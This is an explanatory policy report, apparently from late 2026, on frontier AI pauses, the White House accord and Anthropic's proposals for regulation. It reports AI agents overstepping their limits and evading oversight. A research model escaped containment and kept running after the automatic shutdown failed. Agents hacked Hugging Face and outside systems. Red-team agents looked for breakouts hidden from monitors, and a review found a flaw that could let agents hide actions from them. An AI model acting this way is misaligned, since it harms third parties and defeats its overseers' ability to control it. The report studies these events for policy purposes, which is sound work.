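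Anthropic endorsed the statement and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement from the previous month. OpenAI also offered to help, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had already slowed down.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also started to monitor far more of its internal work. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to stop the activity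 if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Not every company followed OpenAI in slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the slowdown with Meta, whose chief scientist had signed the employees' statement a few weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, so the first slowdown delayed the model by weeks at most.

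The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model without internet access found a gap in the network restrictions while working on a question and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The escape did little harm, but the delay was five times as long as the August rules allow for a serious alert.

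OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models inside the company. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the escape. According to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), that training had already penalised escape attempts. Training a model on a rule therefore does not guarantee that the model will follow it, and Microsoft will face the same difficulty when it trains models on its code.

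OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI first had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired those flaws. They found no easy way out that also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

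The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

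### Anthropic's delay

In early September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had partially paused training, weeks after saying its most capable models did not need a pause. Qianlong adds that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and stopped non-essential training. On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

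On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

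Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That wait would lengthen a one-year development cycle by about 4%, but if AI shortened the cycle to two months, it would add almost a quarter. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait much longer.

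He still rejects a full stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Staff who left

Some employees did not think these changes were enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risk. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). In a post on 8 October titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier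 AI companies*, Bengio advised others to leave too.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", depends partly on where people choose to work. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such refusals, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

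A public resignation can also put pressure on companies if they compete for staff who care about safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious turn. But those who stay can object to a decision before the company carries it out. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Bengio's advice would do harm if the people most likely to raise such concerns followed it and companies replaced them with people who would not raise them.

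### Whether the steps are marketing

A company that calls its product dangerous also suggests that the product is powerful, so critics can see talk of a slowdown as advertising. A pause can also be convenient. Siddiqui points out that when Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff in September, OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription.

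One test of the charge is whether a company that wanted only good publicity would have taken the same step. Such a company could easily have endorsed the employees' statement, which cost nothing to endorse and asked the government to act. The stoppages cost more, but each was limited.

| Step | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
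| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service that businesses build on |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale work, which recovers part of the lost time |

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reported "great cost and delays" to its research. This spending is hard to explain as publicity but might be self-interested, since OpenAI faced a Senate investigation and its agents had broken into its own systems as well as other people's.

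The disclosures were also poor advertising for the companies. OpenAI reported that its automatic shutdown had failed and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some disclosures came late. TechSpot reports that an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health website in June, but the authorities didn't hear of it until September. Google disclosed its three break-ins after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

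Six weeks is a substantial delay for Anthropic. Amodei says that only a few months separate the leading American companies, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it, minus any time it recovers through the smaller-scale work. Investors seemed untroubled. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 11% on the day of the announcement, although they had already begun to recover from an earlier fall. The announcement could not have raised the price at which Anthropic sold its shares to the public, because that sale took place eleven days earlier, but Amodei's September essay came before the sale and could have.

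The charge of marketing therefore fits the endorsements better than the pauses. A more serious weakness of the pauses is that each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Anthropic has changed voluntary promises before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without all the definitions it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic answered that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

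A joint slowdown would remove some of the competitive pressure to break such promises, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. According to TechSpot, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Altman's support for it have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a practical reason to ask the government to set the pace.

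## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page safety accord that let the companies set the pace of AI development. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord has no legal force. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for all AI. The accord's title uses the term in this sense, and its promises cover today's frontier models as well as machines that far exceed human ability.

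### What the companies promised

The signing followed a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Five executives signed for companies that build frontier models: Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Nadella's missing signature is the most notable, because Microsoft trains its own large models and had published a draft code of conduct for them that month.

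Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into computer systems.
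2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Some of these measures could have helped in the summer's incidents. For example, a team or auditor that had tested OpenAI's automatic shutdown beforehand might have found the fault that let September's escaped model keep running. The board committee addresses a different weakness, since the staff who run the controls would report to directors as well as executives. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began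 hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The text adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What the accord leaves out

The accord neither specifies a testing method nor establishes a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see. Such terms can limit what the public learns, as they did when Anthropic redacted METR's report on its research.

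The auditor's task is also limited to checking that controls work as intended, which doesn't establish whether a model is safe enough to build or release. Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch nine out of ten attempts to misuse a model, and an auditor confirms that it does. The company could pass the audit even if the tenth attempt might help someone make a biological weapon. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any "issues", but the accord doesn't define an issue or an adequate fix.

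A capability threshold would help with this by specifying in advance which abilities require stronger safeguards or a halt, but the accord has none. Companies had promised more at an international summit in Seoul two years earlier. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a pledge to add safeguards as needed to keep risks below thresholds defined in advance. That pledge was also voluntary, but outsiders could compare a company's conduct with it.

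When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has no penalty for violations, no deadline for carrying it out and no requirement to publish the auditor's findings. The findings go to the company's own board, so the public may never learn of a bad audit.

The accord could still acquire some legal weight indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. For instance, if an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers might argue that a careful developer would have hired an outside auditor, as six leading companies had promised to do, though a court would not have to agree.

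The promise to meet and set standards creates a legal risk because the president's signature does not exempt anyone from antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and another law firm, Crowell & Moring, warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the meetings may raise similar concerns.

### Why people with opposite forecasts could sign

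Amodei thinks very powerful AI could be close, and he had called for a slowdown earlier that month. Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". Both could sign the accord because it doesn't require them to agree on when superintelligence will arrive or how dangerous it would be. Even someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has reason to stop it from breaking into other companies' computers.

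The accord also placed little burden on the signatories. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. Under the break-even rule, a low cost makes a measure easy to accept, but the benefit includes only the harm it prevents beyond what companies would have prevented anyway. That benefit may be close to zero for a company that already used outside evaluators, and could be larger for one that did not.

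The signatories and the president's advisers soon interpreted the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start". In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called it a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the job as done. If the accord had included a threshold that could delay a model, they would have had to settle this disagreement before signing.

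The accord changed the administration's position on one point, outside evaluation. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI. According to Eastland, these links had risked making outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. Now that he has signed the accord, it is harder for officials to reject outside evaluation altogether, though they can still object to particular evaluators.

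### What has happened since

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He named no members, and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes it was unclear whether the committee's decisions would carry any force. Five days later, he instead announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

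Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It has no statutory authority, so it can recommend rules but cannot impose them on companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

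The task force first met in the week of 12 October. Clayton told CNBC that it had set out "a protocol and path" for ensuring companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and control of and accountability for models, which is the area closest to loss of control.

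The task force's most consequential idea may be a legal duty to report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. A duty to notify governments could shorten delays like Australia's months-long wait to hear about an OpenAI agent's intrusion, and it would not require agreement on how dangerous future models will be.

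By early December there was no sign of a published standard from the companies' meetings or of an auditor named specifically under the accord. Work may be under way privately, since some likely evaluators had met the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the accord. Anthropic has proposed stronger outside scrutiny, in which evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees.

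### Executive Order 14434 and the new name

The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the reason that current systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the older term. Trump's explanation at the White House was that "super is the best word of all". According to the newspaper, the order is also meant to improve the public image of a technology that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs.

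The executive order renames AI "Super Intelligence" but keeps the legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarises the existing statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email spam filter could meet that definition and so count as Super Intelligence in a new federal report, although no researcher would call it superintelligent.

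Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, state laws and international standards keep the old wording. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might find "SI" in a new federal tender and "AI" in its existing contract and the state law that governs the product. The two terms mean the same thing for now, so lawyers can cope with the difference. The order imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties.

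The term causes more confusion in public debate. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Someone who learned the word from the White House could think the two lawmakers wanted to ban every chatbot and spam filter. Conversely, a voter who hears that six companies signed a "Super Intelligence" accord may believe the companies agreed on how to control machines far smarter than people, when they promised to audit the controls on their current products. Pollsters will have to define the term before they ask about it.

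A new legal definition could have larger effects. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress and to recommend whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can change the existing definition. If it adopted a replacement that covered only frontier models, a law that now applies to all AI might stop applying to simple programs, such as those that score loan applications. A broader definition could extend AI laws to software that none of them covers today.

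The 60 days ended on 28 November. The order does not specify whether the draft will be made public, and by early December there appeared to be no public report that Kratsios had delivered it.

Trump was still promoting the name that day. In a post reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he criticised a Fox News presenter for saying "artificial" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. In October he had called people who use the old term "THE ENEMY". But in a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

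The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but would probably need a formal rule to bind them. The SEC would have to weigh the rule's costs, and companies could sue, arguing that it compelled their speech. Such a rule might also make filings less clear. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a company that gives such a warning needs separate words for the models it sells now and the far stronger ones it may build.

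### The case for speed

Trump opposes slowing AI development. He rebuked Amodei on social media for the September pledge to slow down, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. His main reason is competition, particularly with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the White House, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and added that there would probably be no second place.

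Others in the administration apply the same reasoning to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, Kratsios argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation.

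If the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent advantage, even a short delay could be very damaging to a country with a narrow lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he also wants the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian states. But the argument assumes the winner could control what it built. If nobody could, arriving first would bring the danger sooner and give the winner no lasting advantage. The argument is also weaker if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, because a country a few months behind could still catch up in the ways that matter.

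The race is a better argument against a pause than against mandatory audits, because a company can usually keep training while an auditor examines its controls. The six companies have also promised to do this work whether or not a law requires it, so they can hardly object that the work itself would ruin them. They could still object to the paperwork, or to letting an official decide that an audit was inadequate.

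Voluntary promises have the advantage of speed. The leaders signed the accord after one lunch, and companies can revise a standard more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue and has cited the risk-management models used by the SEC and the Federal Reserve. But both agencies have legal powers over the firms they supervise, and a bank that ignores its supervisor can face penalties, so these models are not examples of self-regulation.

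### The case against self-policing

Critics focus on this lack of legal power. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). A Newsweek commentary, summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the new task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, so a later president could abandon it.

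The companies' record supports the critics. President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, and three years later agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. There might have been more incidents without those commitments. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened safety commitments of their own, partly because of what competitors might do. The accord does not remove that pressure, because it gives a company no assurance that its rivals will keep their word.

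## Anthropic's proposal for a waiting period and power to block models

Two months after signing the White House accord, Amodei asked Congress for much stricter rules. His outline, published on 30 November 2026, would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous frontier model. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants a law because one company that breaks its promises is enough to put the public at risk.

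Anthropic's position hardened over the year, but not steadily. In October the company was circulating a draft bill that was weaker in several ways than its June proposals.

### The June framework

On 5 June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder, saw a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could create its own successor without human involvement.

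The same month, Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airliners and wanted a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" its deployment.

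The framework covered only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Their duties would include publishing a risk report at least every six months, reporting serious security incidents within 15 days and engaging an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning them. Anthropic also asked for investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

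Amodei preferred to begin with the dangers already emerging, and did not yet ask for a limit on how fast AI may improve. He thought governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.

### The September essay

By September Amodei had decided that AI was improving too fast, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

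Amodei proposed "pacing", or slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

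### The October draft bill

On 16 October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June proposal, would not be a ground for blocking.

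Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could stop it. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Companies could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The threshold was high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. The Hugging Face attack, which Amodei had just cited as a reason to slow the whole industry, did very little economic damage.

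The draft also included preemption, meaning the federal law would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had wanted Congress to do this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes the draft as contradicting the company's statement that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law.

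Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought its rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, but that the draft gave auditors better access to information. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this assessment but is much harsher, and concludes that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

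Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because the ideas in the September essay were too new to turn into legal text. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. In the reply, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to narrow the preemption clause so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.

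### What changed by 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for broader blocking powers than Anthropic had proposed in either June or October.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public |
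| Who decides | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Yield only to a federal law at least as strict | Yield on disclosure, audits and incident reports | May go further in most areas |

The powers over training and internal use matter most for preventing loss of control because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

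The October draft had handled liability by leaving state common law in place. Amodei has since said explicitly that a company that obeys the new rules would still have to pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. For example, a developer whose model passed every required test could still owe damages if its staff had ignored a known fault. Amodei does not think lawsuits are enough on their own, and thezvi agrees with him on both points.

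### Risk assessments and licensed testing

The first of Amodei's five principles is that a company should assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents, though it could share the most sensitive details with only evaluators or regulators. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for commercial releases. Assessing a model before training is harder because a company has to predict the model's capabilities from earlier ones.

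thezvi supports the requirement but expects that a reluctant company could satisfy it with a document that means little. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside it. Independent audits of the assessments would help. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, questioned one of the company's main conclusions.

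The second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. Under the White House accord, each company can choose its own auditor. Licensing fills this gap because the government could withdraw the licence of a tester that was too lenient.

The leading companies already let outsiders test their models, so thezvi asks what would make the tests binding. Amodei's answer is the power to block models, but its usefulness depends on what the tests can establish. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's potential dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

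Their objection is strongest when a test is inconclusive, as when outside testers could not tell OpenAI whether Astra was safe. Amodei now writes that the government should be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk", which seems to require officials to prove the danger. But his comparison with aircraft implies that developers should have to prove safety, since an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of plane until the FAA has certified it.

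### Embedded evaluators

The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already begun to do. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Amodei sees this as the step that makes other promises verifiable. An evaluator who sees the training process could check, for instance, whether researchers had stopped using a new model during a waiting period.

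Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms of METR's employee-level access to Anthropic. Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

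Only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators get less information, and some, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither company has fully given evaluators employee-like access, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and awkward.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison shows the weakness of a team of six. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and predicts that METR's group will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the group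 to grow as the models become more capable. Unlike bank examiners, METR's group also has no legal authority over the company.

The arrangement is less than two months old, so there is little evidence on how well it works. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that began earlier. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from that report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

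That is a reasonable concern, and embedded evaluators will face it too. They can see sensitive material without publishing it, but a regulator would need the same access to act on what the evaluators found. Otherwise the public has to trust the judgement of a small nonprofit that depends on the company for access.

### The waiting period

Amodei's fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He would allow some use of AI in AI research, because companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, but he opposes letting a model build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes a fixed period during which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" may not help improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing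 to pace the frontier*). The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Withdrawing a new model from research for a while interrupts the feedback loop and gives people time to study the model before it helps build the next one.

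The effect depends on how quickly a company produces new generations. If nothing else changes,

slowdown = (days to build a generation + days of waiting) / days to build a generation

If each generation of models takes 120 days to build and must then wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, the cycle grows to 195 days and progress takes about 1.6 times as long. If AI has cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 105 days and progress takes 3.5 times as long. The rule therefore slows a company most when its research is fastest. The table also includes the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

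| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 45 days | 1.3 times as long | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The middle row may be close to Anthropic's present pace. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Some of the training probably overlapped, and a law might not count each model as significantly more capable than the last.

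A fixed wait also limits the speed of an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, the first generation took twelve months and each model sped up the work by 50%, so any number of generations could fit into 36 months. With a 75-day wait between generations, the first ten would take about 58 months and the first twenty about 83. However fast the research became, a company could complete fewer than five generations a year.

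All these figures are upper bounds because researchers can keep using older models during the wait. Suppose the previous model lets them work half as fast as the new one would. During the 75-day wait they would do 37.5 days' work, so a 120-day generation would take 157.5 days instead of 195. The slowdown would fall from a factor of 1.6 to 1.3, and for a 45-day generation from 2.7 to 1.8.

The waiting period limits how often a company can use a better model, but not how much better each one can be. A company could respond by making larger jumps between generations, or many small improvements while arguing that none is "significantly greater". Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

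Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop developing such systems, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14 days. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations, the waits will have gained them 84 days. Waits of 75 days would gain them 450 days, or about fifteen months. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. On Häggström's assumption, the legal minimum might provide enough time to be useful, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would not.

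### Safety standards that rise with capability

The fifth principle deals with the size of jumps in capability. According to Common Dreams, it would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, so that safeguards keep up with capability across the industry.

The power to block models is an if-then commitment with legal force, so it would bind competitors equally. But someone would still have to define the thresholds and the safeguards. A regulator would also face the same ambiguous test results as Anthropic did, but from several companies at once. The waiting period is cruder but easier to enforce, because a regulator can count days more easily than it can measure dangerous abilities.

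### Whether Anthropic is writing rules for its rivals

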